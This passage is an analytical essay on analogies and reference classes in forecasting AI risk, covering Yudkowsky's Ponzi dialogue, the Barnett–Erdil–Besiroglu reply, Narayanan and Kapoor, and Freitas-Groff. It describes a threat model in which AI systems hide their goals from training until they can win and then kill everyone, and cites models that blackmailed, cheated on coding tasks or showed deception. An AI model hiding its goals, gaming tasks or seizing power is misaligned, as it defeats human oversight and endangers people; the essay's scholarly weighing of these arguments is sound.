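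John Norton doubts that any general test can separate good analogies from bad ones. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that facts about the particular subject, rather than any universal rule, justify inferences from past to future or from one case to another. In 1610 Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and compared them to mountain peaks that catch the sun before the plains do. Norton thinks Galileo's conclusion that the moon has mountains depended mainly on the fact that straight rays of sunlight cast the moon's shadows, and little on the moon's resemblance to the Earth. Given that fact, Galileo could infer the mountains by geometry and calculate that the highest was about four miles tall. He could equally have compared the moon to a head turning towards a lantern, where the nose lights up before the rest of the face.

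On this view, people improve an analogy by learning more about the subject. Engineers did this with the Reynolds analogy, named after the nineteenth-century engineer Osborne Reynolds. Gas flowing through a pipe loses momentum to the walls through friction, and it also loses heat to them. If the same mechanism causes both losses, engineers can calculate the heat loss from the friction, which is easier to measure. The formula is St = f/8, where St measures heat transfer and f measures friction. Engineers tested the formula and found that it holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids and for smooth flow.

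Bartha agrees with Norton that analogies have no universal logic, but objects that people often need an analogy before they know the fact that would justify it. Some nineteenth-century physicists compared the light from hydrogen atoms to the sound of a tuning fork, and so looked for whole-number ratios between the light's frequencies. They had no independent evidence that atoms vibrate like tuning forks, and the comparison eventually failed, but it was reasonable to look. Most comparisons between advanced AI and older cases are at this early stage. Bartha's test can show which of them deserve investigation, but relying on one requires the kind of fact that Norton asks for.

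### Two invented fraud comparisons

Suppose investigators find that a fund was a Ponzi scheme. It paid investors more than it earned, it made up the difference with new investors' money, and no outsider could check its assets. The first two features made its collapse inevitable once withdrawals exceeded deposits, and the third let it last as long as it did. The fund also had a famous founder, luxurious offices and a waiting list.

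Suppose people compare two businesses to this fund. One is a lender that offers depositors 2 percent a month and lets nobody examine its loans. The other makes water pumps and pays dividends from profits that outside auditors have confirmed.

| Feature of the failed fund | Critical factor? | Lender | Pump maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid out more than it earned | Yes | Unknown | No |
| Paid old investors with new investors' money | Yes | Unknown | No |
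| Let no outsider check its assets | Yes | Yes | No |
| Had a famous founder | No | No | Yes |
| Had luxurious offices | No | No | Yes |
| Had a waiting list | No | No | Yes |

The lender shares only one known feature with the fund, but that feature is a critical factor and no critical factor is known to be missing, so the analogy passes Bartha's test. This is a good reason to demand an audit, although the audit might show that the lender is honest. The pump maker shares three features with the fund, but the analogy fails because the company lacks all three critical factors. Its shares could still be overpriced, but judging that by analogy would mean comparing it to a bubble, which has different critical factors.

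### The Ponzi dialogue

In *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024), Yudkowsky applies the demand for causes to a fraud and then to AI. The main speakers are the Spokesperson for Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated, an Epistemologist (who studies what justifies a belief), and a Scientist torn between them. The company's founder is Bernie Bankman, whose name recalls the convicted fraudsters Bernie Madoff and Sam Bankman-Fried.

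The Spokesperson begins by noting that everyone who invested with Bankman got back 144 percent of their money two years later, a gain of 20 percent a year (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). He urges the audience to ignore theories about Bankman's motives and finances and to expect the same result for the next investors, which he considers the purely empirical prediction.

The Epistemologist answers that no prediction is purely empirical. The Spokesperson predicts that future investors will get 144 percent, as past investors did. This prediction relies on an assumption that links past payments to future ones, and nobody has observed that link any more than they have observed the future payments. The Epistemologist adds that the record covers only investors who withdrew their money. Those who left it in have not yet tested whether they can get it back.

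At least two assumptions fit the record. Bankman may be investing well and honestly returning the profits, or he may be paying old investors with new investors' money. His honesty is a hidden cause, so "he is honest" is as much a theory as "he is scheming." The Spokesperson asks why a greedy man would give any money back. The Epistemologist replies that the payments attract larger sums, and that Bankman may also want to keep his friends and social standing. The payments are therefore evidence of honesty only to the extent that an honest manager would be more likely to make them than a dishonest one.

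The Spokesperson then asks whether the Epistemologist is certain that the next investors will lose their money. The Epistemologist isn't, because a Ponzi scheme can survive for another two years if enough new money comes in. The Spokesperson calls this theory unfalsifiable and praises his own for making a bold prediction that could be proved wrong. The Epistemologist compares two people who disagree about a coin. One thinks it is fair, and the other thinks it always lands heads. A single toss can refute the second person but not the first, yet this is no reason to believe that the coin always lands heads. Someone watching a man run towards a cliff may not know whether he will be falling in five seconds, but this doesn't make it more likely that he will go over the edge without falling.

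This is a good answer to anyone who demands a date, and the Epistemologist's theory can still be tested in other ways. If auditors found that Bankman's investments really earned 20 percent a year, the Epistemologist would be wrong.

The Scientist still feels it is more empirical to expect the past to continue. The Epistemologist asks whether Bankman's returns will also continue after a nuclear war, or after the end of the universe. The Scientist says no, because the observations all come from present economic conditions. But the Scientist is using a theory to decide where the observations apply. The Epistemologist could just as well say that they all come from the phase in which a fraudster collects money, and don't apply to the phase in which he takes it.

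The Epistemologist admits that simple extrapolation is sometimes justified. Physicists have got the same value for the mass of an electron for a century, and they should expect the same value next year, because an electron has no known parts that might change and no other evidence suggests that its mass will. A fund, by contrast, has a manager, accounts and customers. People know a lot about how funds behave, including that it is extremely hard to earn a reliable 20 percent every year and that people do run schemes like the one the Epistemologist suspects. The Spokesperson, who has something to sell, wants the audience to look only at the data he has picked.

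A new character, the Listener, then carries the argument over to AI by describing five stages that AI systems might go through:

1. They are too simple to consider harming people, so there is probably not much behind their good behaviour.
2. They sometimes talk about wiping out humanity, without any deep drive to do it. The example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Companies then train their models not to talk this way, and from then on nobody can trust what the models say as a guide to what they would otherwise be thinking.
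3. They have more coherent goals, but training may still be able to remove the goals that show. The Listener compares them to a seven-year-old child.
4. They know what people want to see, so they hide their goals and training no longer removes them.
5. They work out that they would win if they acted, and they kill everyone.

The Listener calls this a vast oversimplification of one way things could go. If it is roughly right, good behaviour in the early stages is weak evidence about systems that can deceive, and people would see good behaviour in the fourth stage whether or not the system was safe. Someone who reasons that AI won't destroy the world because it hasn't so far is making the Spokesperson's mistake.

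This analogy partly passes Bartha's test. Bankman's scheme depended on a hidden aim that conflicted with his investors' interests, knowledge of what they were watching for, a benefit from behaving well in the meantime, and a later chance to take more. AI systems clearly have a counterpart to the benefit from behaving well, because developers reward good behaviour in training and correct or withdraw models that behave badly. The dispute is over whether these systems have, or will have, hidden aims. Like the comparison between the lender and the failed fund, this one is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it does not show what an investigation would find.

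### When to stop at the base rate

Near the end of the dialogue, a heckler asks whether the outside view proves that people sometimes do better when they stop thinking. The Epistemologist says this is rare, and that people can claim to take the outside view only if there is just one defensible reference class and the new case is as similar to the members of that class as they are to one another. Holiday shopping qualifies, because this year's shopping differs from last year's no more than last year's differed from the year before.

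Yudkowsky complained in 2010 that people were using the phrase "outside view" to end discussions in which neither condition held. One LessWrong user had dismissed the idea of an AI that rapidly improves itself by grouping it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, all of which had supposedly failed. Hanson instead compared such an AI to the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which sped up growth, and estimated that the next economy would double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a reference class, he would pick the origin of life and the beginning of human design. Whichever forecast came true, its supporters could say afterwards that they had picked the right class. Base rates predict homework well, but that doesn't justify ending the discussion with any of these comparisons. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes, even if this gave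 only weak and vague predictions.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, and that warning people about a weak kind of argument is different from trying to end the conversation. Yudkowsky granted that Hanson did not usually try to end it. Hanson's *Abstraction, Not Analogy* also rejects the division of similarities into surface and deep ones. A hammer's colour and texture are surface features to someone working out how hard it is to carry around, but they are what matters to someone who wants to hang it on a wall. Hanson thinks that research on innovation and economic growth shows which features matter for predicting the effects of machine minds. His point fits Bartha's test, in which the critical factors also depend on what one is trying to predict. But it means that Hanson has to show that the causes of earlier jumps in growth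 would also operate with AI, and he and Yudkowsky disagree about whether they would.

Yudkowsky's two conditions are too strict as rules for when to use past cases at all. They would have ruled out the forecast for the Edinburgh tram, since one could defend either all railways or only trams as the reference class. Yet Flyvbjerg found large average overruns on railways, roads, bridges and tunnels, so several classes would have given the planners reason to raise their estimate. A forecaster can learn from past cases without knowing which class is right, as long as the plausible ones all shift the estimate in the same direction. The conditions make more sense as rules for when to rely on the base rate alone. Kahneman did not do that, since he adjusted the base rate for the details of the case.

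The condition about similarity also runs into the difficulty Venn noticed, because judging which similarities matter takes some inside view of the case.

### Is the Spokesperson a straw man?

A reader who reviewed Yudkowsky's dialogue objected that nobody argues like the Spokesperson, having looked for examples in 2024 and found none. The reader later asked Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model, for some. Its first concrete suggestion was the computer scientist Andrew Ng's 2015 remark that fearing killer robots is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But Ng accepted that killer robots might exist one day, so he was not simply extrapolating from their not existing yet.

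Another reader defended the exaggeration as a *reductio ad absurdum*. If an argument would also show that a Ponzi scheme is safe, something is wrong with the argument. This reader thought that people who dismiss the danger as "hypothetical" rely on the same intuition without spelling it out, which is probably true of some of them. But refuting a bad argument for optimism doesn't refute better ones, and some AI optimists have theories about what goes on inside the systems.

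The defender's own example was *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the three founders of the AI company Mechanize. It responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training gives AI systems alien drives that only mostly coincide with being helpful. Their evidence includes a model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and Grok, a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler." Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare, and that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all recognisably human, so these cases fit a theory of human drives better. Unlike the Spokesperson, they accept that there is a hidden cause and argue about what it is.

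One reply from readers was that an alien mind that wanted to persuade or threaten people would do so in human terms, so human-looking misbehaviour is weak evidence against alien drives. The other was that a system could be dangerous without alien drives, since a single human with vastly superior intelligence and ordinary selfish preferences could be a disaster for everyone else. This second reply makes the argument about alien drives less important, but another reader pointed out that it also replaces Yudkowsky and Soares's argument with a different one.

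Barnett and colleagues imagine a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker might be generous or planning to poison everyone. Both theories explain the cookies, but nobody should take the second seriously without specific evidence of a plot. Barnett and colleagues think the same of the theory that friendly AI systems are hiding murderous goals.

The cookies and the Ponzi scheme involve the same inference from good behaviour that could have an innocent or a sinister explanation. The conclusions differ because people already know that poisoners are rare among colleagues and that honest funds are rare among those that offer a steady 20 percent return. Suppose that 95 of every 100 such funds are frauds and that one in a million colleagues with cookies is a poisoner. If honest and dishonest people behave identically at first, seeing that behaviour changes neither figure.

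The Epistemologist's verdict on Bankman therefore relies heavily on experience of other funds. An investor could reach it with no theory of Bankman's mind, just by checking how similar offers had turned out. AI has no agreed counterpart, because nobody has a record of many systems as capable as people showing how many turned out to have hidden goals. Someone who compares AI to Bankman starts with a high probability of deception, and someone who compares it to the colleague starts with a tiny one, but neither parable gives a reason to use its probability.

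Yudkowsky and Soares point out that developers train an AI system over and over until it sounds friendly, whereas nobody trained the office colleague to bring cookies. This makes the system's friendly words weak evidence about its goals, but it doesn't show that those goals are bad.

### The analogy to evolution

Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of relying on a loose analogy themselves. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, and it produced people who love ice cream, which nobody could easily have predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from *gradient descent*, the method developers use to train AI systems by repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside them to improve performance. They conclude that developers will not be able to predict what a mature AI system wants. If this conclusion rests only on a resemblance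 between evolution and training, Yudkowsky is breaking his own rule.

Barnett and colleagues argue that the causes differ. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds far less information than the brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter in the network that produces the behaviour. They think human learning is a closer comparison. A child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too.

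One reader answered that being able to adjust every parameter does not mean controlling the result. Developers adjust them using a simple measure of error and a simple updating rule, which together would easily fit into a genome. The genome also contains rules for building a brain and changing it through experience. The reader thought developers have no finer control than evolution had, and may have less.

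In Bartha's terms, they disagree about which factors were critical. If humans ended up with unexpected desires because selection could only work indirectly through genes, then the difference that Barnett and colleagues describe is critical and the analogy fails. If they did because selection rewarded results that many different desires could produce, the analogy holds, since training also rewards results. The comparison to a child also depends on shared causes. Children may absorb their community's morals partly because they are born wanting approval, an instinct that an AI system may lack.

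Yudkowsky and Soares can also make their case without mentioning evolution. Many different goals could lead an AI system to behave well in training, so its good behaviour does not show which of them it has. This is a causal argument of the kind Yudkowsky recommends, but it shows only that bad goals are possible. Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that training is extremely unlikely to produce goals that match our own. To support that claim, they need a reason to think that most of the goals training might produce are bad.

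Barnett and colleagues call the theory unfalsifiable. Unlike the Spokesperson, they ask for predictions about the systems that would come before a murderous superintelligence, rather than a date or an example of one. The reply about the coin doesn't meet this demand. Some readers responded that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that a logical argument can still be sound in the meantime. That is true, but the Epistemologist could at least propose an audit of Bankman's accounts. In the Listener's five stages, good behaviour is expected at almost every point before the end, so the theory's supporters need to name another observation that would count against it.

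Barnett and colleagues also doubt that AI systems will go straight from being too weak to resist to being strong enough to win. Microsoft is already in between, since it would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in this middle range, where people can notice problems and correct them. In the Listener's story, systems hide their goals until they are able to win. If some misjudged their chances and acted too early, people would get a warning.

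Yudkowsky and Soares answer with another analogy. If people enslaved a brood of unfriendly young dragons, the dragons would roast their captors once they matured, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them easier to tame. The comparison fails Bartha's first requirement because there are no known cases to check for a connection between how fast dragons grow and how they treat people.

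## The case that advanced AI has no usable reference class

Nobody has observed an AI system strong enough to overpower humanity. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and doctoral candidate Sayash Kapoor, both at Princeton, conclude that any figure for the chance of human extinction from AI is a guess, and that governments should not act on it. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, but they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom has to be able to explain why, and that a number alone is not an explanation. If the two researchers announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence.

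### Where a probability can come from

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting past cases (induction), calculating from a model (deduction), or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment.

Car insurers use induction from past drivers to estimate a new driver's risk. The estimate might vary by 20 percent depending on which drivers they count, which they can tolerate. Past cases are less useful the more the process behind them differs from the process behind the new event. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is a matter of degree and that no class is ever uniquely correct, but they consider extinction from AI an extreme case. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main unknowns are whether anyone can build a superintelligent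 AI and whether they would lose control of it, and that none of these classes helps answer either question. Deaths that AI has already caused are no better as a starting point. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that a trend line through them would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would describe today's systems rather than the future ones that people worry about.

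A forecaster with a reliable model doesn't need past cases of the event itself. No human has seen an asteroid end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Scientists can also calculate, partly from nuclear weapons tests, how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Forecasters have no such model for AI, because the outcome depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI. Some researchers estimate the computing power that human-level AI will need by assuming that it matches the brain's. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much less reliable than anything in the asteroid calculation. The estimate also has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI.

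That leaves judgment. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting methods that have worked well in geopolitics, spent months trying to persuade one another. They gave these estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.25% | Close to 0% |
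| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| 75th percentile | 12% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor examined the participants' reasons and found speculation anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity. The estimates vary so widely that many must be badly wrong, but there is no way to tell from the tournament which ones are.

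Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is not enough reason to trust someone's forecast about advanced AI. Skill at calling elections, they say, would not make anyone believe the same person's unexplained forecast of an alien landing. They also make a statistical argument. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same, but reports 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95 percent chance of a better Brier score. It would take about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The forecasters differ on only 1 percent of events, and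 only slightly there, so luck on the other events outweighs the difference.

These numbers are large because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, luck on the other 99 percent of questions cancels out, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either score. If every question concerns an event with a true chance below 1 percent, about 1,000 are enough. People can therefore catch a forecaster who exaggerates small risks, provided the risks are of a kind that occurs often, such as the failure of a machine part. Extinction is not that kind of risk, so the argument about track records depends on the argument about reference classes.

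Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to give higher estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor mention reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk only in a footnote, where they call these reasons less persuasive and say that people who want to restrict freedom must justify their numbers. That is a reasonable way to assign the burden of proof, but it isn't evidence that the true risk is low.

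### Electricity as a precedent

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, draws on earlier technologies throughout, mainly electricity. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity figures. Factory owners gained little by replacing steam with electricity until they rearranged their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy for similar reasons.

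This need not contradict an essay that dismissed the industrial revolution as a reference class a year earlier, because the two essays are about different outcomes. The earlier one denies that past technologies can supply a probability of extinction, though it allows that they offer qualitative lessons. *AI as Normal Technology* uses them to predict how quickly a technology will spread, and there are many past cases of that. Narayanan and Kapoor can also name a cause that the old cases share with AI, which is that organisations are slow to change however good the machine is. Yudkowsky asks for this kind of link between old cases and new ones.

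Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI differs from earlier technologies in obvious ways but is similar enough that established patterns should hold unless specific evidence points the other way. People can dispute whether such evidence already exists. By one count, 40 percent of American adults had adopted generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20 percent for personal computers within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a computer cost far more than a chatbot does, and that the count leaves out how many hours people spend using either.

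The critique *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies and therefore normal. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that they sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restate their thesis as the causal claim that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which gives everyone many chances to intervene. They add that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one without the other.

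The two essays are harder to reconcile on safety. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that people will keep control partly because of how organisations have adopted technology before. In its example, a robot that stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them quickly would never get a more important job. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, and stopped when regulators made them bear the cost. If these cases are good evidence that people will keep control of advanced AI, we can learn more about the risk from the past than the 2024 essay allows. Otherwise, Narayanan and Kapoor have less reason to be confident. As in Yudkowsky's dialogue, a system that hid its goals would also pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they consider it an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect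 it.

They could reply that they are drawing qualitative lessons, not estimating probabilities. But they describe their picture as the median outcome, and a median gives little information about unlikely disasters. Someone could agree that AI will most likely spread as electricity did and still put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent.

Since then they have been more explicit about where the precedent stops applying. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, said the framework holds unless a discontinuity makes future effects look very different from past ones. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. The previous year's guide had said the thesis would hold even then. Narayanan still doubts that such a breakthrough would transform the economy quickly, because a new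 drug, for instance, would still need clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the opposing view that self-improving AI will arrive within a few years and change the world very soon after. The two sides thus largely agree on what would make electricity a bad precedent, but they disagree about how soon it will come and how much it could change while laboratories, regulators and customers move at their usual pace.

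Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge another limit to their argument in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Slow adoption doesn't protect against criminals, who can use a new tool without first reorganising a company. For misuse, they consider whether attackers or defenders gain more from the tool. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone could download them, but defenders used them to repair their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early years of the internet were rough, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

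### Precedents that ended tolerably

Even someone who looks for shared causes has to start from cases that come to mind, and the historian Adam Tooze thinks those cases are too comforting. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) observes that people compare the present to fascism, which the Allies defeated, or to the nuclear arms race, which governments managed. In their uncertainty, they turn to history and find a story with a reassuring end, which is more effective when left unspoken. They talk more about the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, than about Hiroshima. Tooze accepts that a hopeful story can rally people, but he thinks it also leads them to underestimate the danger and novelty of their situation.

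The bias is unavoidable with extinction because humanity survived every precedent in its history. A reference class built from those precedents has an extinction rate of zero, however dangerous the events were. But people also choose frightening analogies. Investors lose their money in Yudkowsky's Ponzi scheme, and some forecasters use animal extinctions as precedents. Tooze's argument gives us a reason to check how someone picked a precedent, but it doesn't show that the precedent is wrong.

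Tooze separately objects to the Manhattan Project comparison because ascetic scientists wrestling with their consciences built the bomb, whereas greed, junk bonds and financial engineering drive the AI race. He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. This difference in causes matters for predicting whether governments could stop AI development, but much less for judging whether the technology is dangerous. Tooze's substitute is a mixture of *Dr Strangelove*, *The Big Short* and the greedy financier Gordon Gekko, so even he describes the new situation with parts of old stories. In *What times are these*, he says that the range of possible answers about AI's economic impact is spectacular and that no one knows which is right.

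### What reasoning alone can show

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave a reason to doubt that reasoning from first principles can replace unreliable precedents in predicting the future of AI. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he argued that nobody can discover what causes what by reasoning alone. In Hume's example, the newly created Adam, even with perfect powers of reason, could not have inferred from the clearness and fluidity of water that it would suffocate him. Adam would have had to learn this from experience, because there is no contradiction in the idea of water that people can breathe.

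Nobody has experience of AI systems far more capable than people, so by Hume's argument nobody can deduce whether such systems would turn on us. This counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence that training will produce the wrong goals, unless observations support it, and equally against anyone who calls a catastrophe impossible. The argument also gives no grounds for putting the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent.

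Hume also thought that people assume from habit, and cannot prove, that the future will resemble the past. Narayanan and Kapoor's default that established patterns will continue depends on the same assumption. But few forecasts rely on reasoning alone. An engineer who knows the steel and the loads can predict that a bridge of a new design will stand, and the asteroid estimate similarly combines observation and theory. Researchers can already observe how training changes present AI systems, but they don't know how far those findings apply to much more capable ones.

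Narayanan and Kapoor hope that research can narrow this gap. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts disastrously against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that the true risk may be zero and that further study could show it. They put the asteroid YR4 in the same category. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. A speculative risk can therefore have a useful probability while it is still unresolved. But the astronomers could estimate that probability because they knew how large their measurement errors were, and nobody knows how large the errors in theories of AI are.

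### Deciding without a number

The main objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments have to decide anyway. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. The rule pays for itself on average if that chance is above 0.2 percent. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as though the chance were lower, even if no one has written a figure down, and an unwritten figure is harder to criticise. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus also argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities let people track who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this works for milestones such as test results and economic effects, but no one can score a forecast of extinction.

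Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the calculation. It assumes that the rule would halve the risk, but they think some restrictions would make a disaster more likely, for instance by leaving everyone dependent on a few companies' models and their shared flaws. The government would then also have to estimate how the rule changes the risk, which is as hard as estimating the risk itself. They prefer policies with *robustness*, which still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. If better security for hospital computers costs $1 billion and prevents $2 billion of ordinary crime, it is worth buying however likely an AI catastrophe is. Their own list includes early warning systems, research on risks, protection for whistleblowers and stricter screening of orders for synthetic biology. They group these under *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover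 from it.

People with quite different expectations can give similar advice. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a RAND paper on how the United States should prepare for superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that concept incoherent as people usually understand it. Because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown, RAND recommends spending money now to keep options open, including on AI safety, public understanding of AI and emergency plans.

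Governments can't use robustness to decide on a policy that would help in one future and do harm in another. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that releasing powerful models openly would spread defences and competition if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend that governments cautiously promote such releases for now and prepare to change course. This recommendation fails their own test of robustness, and a government that followed it would be betting that AI is normal. A reader of the 2024 essay made a similar complaint about its demand that policies help even if the risk is negligible, asking whether they shouldn't also help if the risk is high. The reader added that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development would increase it.

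To break the tie, they appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This gives a government a reason to leave AI development unrestricted without estimating the danger. But people who think the danger is serious can reasonably object to developers exposing them to it without their consent.

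## The case for combining many reference classes

Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed the reference classes that forecasters have used for AI and found that none helps to estimate the chance of extinction. Some forecasters agree that every class is a poor match but still use them. They weight each class by how relevant it seems, average the results, and adjust the average for what they know about the specific case.

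Averaging reference classes helps because their errors partly cancel. Suppose the true rate is 10 percent and two classes give 2 and 20 percent. They are off by 8 and 10 points, but their average of 11 percent is off by only one. If both classes were too high, at 20 and 30 percent, the average would be off by 15 points, which is worse than the better class but no worse, on average, than picking one of the two at random. Averaging is for forecasters who don't know which class is best, and it can't remove an error that all the classes share.

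### Using several outside views

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, recommended this method in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013). He agreed with Yudkowsky that an outside view works best when the past cases and the new one have similar causes. He preferred an inside view when people understand the causes well and have few similar cases.

His example of the second situation was the speed at which a computer chip performs one operation after another. This speed had risen for decades through several changes of hardware, so an outside view predicted that it would keep rising. Engineers who looked at the details could see that chips would soon produce more heat than they could shed, and the rise stopped in 2004. A researcher who later checked the industry's published forecasts found that they contained warnings about the obstacles and their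 rough timing, but found nobody who had predicted that the rise would stop. The editions from 2001 to 2005 still included projected speeds that proved far too high, though these were described as targets.

Muehlhauser focused mainly on cases where people have neither close precedents nor a good understanding of the causes. Yudkowsky objected that a forecaster who relies on one reference class in such a case claims to know too much, for instance that the next economy will take between a month and a year to double. Muehlhauser proposed using many classes. For example, someone choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city can combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and the fact that they usually enjoy Asian food, giving more weight to whichever has best predicted their enjoyment in the past.

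The diner can then adjust the result. Suppose they have just eaten miracle fruit, which makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. The reviews don't cover this situation, but someone who knows what the fruit does can predict that dinner will taste odd. Muehlhauser also suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are others.

The weights are harder to choose for advanced AI than the restaurant example suggests. A diner can check each source of advice against many past meals, and election forecasters, whom Muehlhauser also mentions, can check polls against past elections. Nobody can check which reference class best predicts the effects of advanced AI, so the weights have to come from judgment.

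### Six classes for superhuman AI

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried the method on AI anyway. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), he collected past cases that might resemble the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is more capable than people in every area. He used these cases to estimate the chance that such AI causes human extinction and the share of humanity's resources that it comes to control. The table gives his weighted averages for the first fifty years.

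| Class | Measure of extinction | Average | Measure of control | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Share of other species that died out | 6.7% | Share of land, living matter and other resources it took | 6.0% |
| Other threats to human survival | Chance that asteroids, bioweapons and the like kill everyone | 0.005% | None | |
| Past inventions | Chance that a threatening invention causes extinction | 3.9% | Chance that a major invention transforms the world | 13.7% |
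| AI systems so far | Chance of an incident that kills 8 billion people | 0.07% | Share of the economy that AI could automate | 30.5% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | None | |
| Governments and companies | None | | Share of spending, jobs and assets they control | 20.0% |

Freitas-Groff began by weighting the estimates equally. He then gave less weight to estimates that largely repeated one another and more to classes he thought had a strong case. He gave the most weight to the class of more capable species, the second most to the class of other threats, and far less to the rest.

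Freitas-Groff prefers the species class because he thinks most arguments about dangerous AI are really about intelligence. If an intelligent system will seek resources whatever its goals are, intelligent animals should have done so too, so their history tests the argument. He is trying to meet Yudkowsky's demand for shared causes. One objection is that humans wiped out other species through hunting and disease, which may have no counterpart in AI. Freitas-Groff answers that both are ways of expanding into an environment without regard for whatever else lives there, and that an AI could do the same by other means.

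He also had to guess how fast an AI would act, since humans took thousands of years to do what they did. He measured time partly in calendar years, by which a new intelligent species has almost no effect early on, and partly in computation performed, by which an AI could get through the equivalent of human history within fifty years.

For the class of other threats, he kept only estimates that had some basis in data. He expected them to be too low for AI, because a superhuman AI might pursue a goal, unlike an asteroid. They could also be too high, because scientists have good evidence that a large asteroid can cause a mass extinction but no comparable evidence about AI.

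Estimates from the remaining classes depend more on how one defines a disaster. Among consumer products, they range from about one in five billion, the chance of dying from recalled meat, to 58.5 percent, the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years. Freitas-Groff had so few recorded deaths from existing AI systems that no standard statistical curve fitted them, and he warned readers to be very sceptical of any extrapolation from them to 8 billion.

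He went through a timeline of past inventions and picked out those for which he could imagine a story ending in extinction. None had caused it, so he used a formula for estimating the rate of an event that has never been observed. The estimate was 5.0 percent when he counted categories of invention, 0.6 percent when he counted inventions one by one, and 6.3 percent when he estimated the number of threatening inventions from the share of today's emerging technologies that people consider dangerous. He regards such figures as upper limits, because the formula leaves out everything else we know, including that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years.

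### Two averages of the same figures

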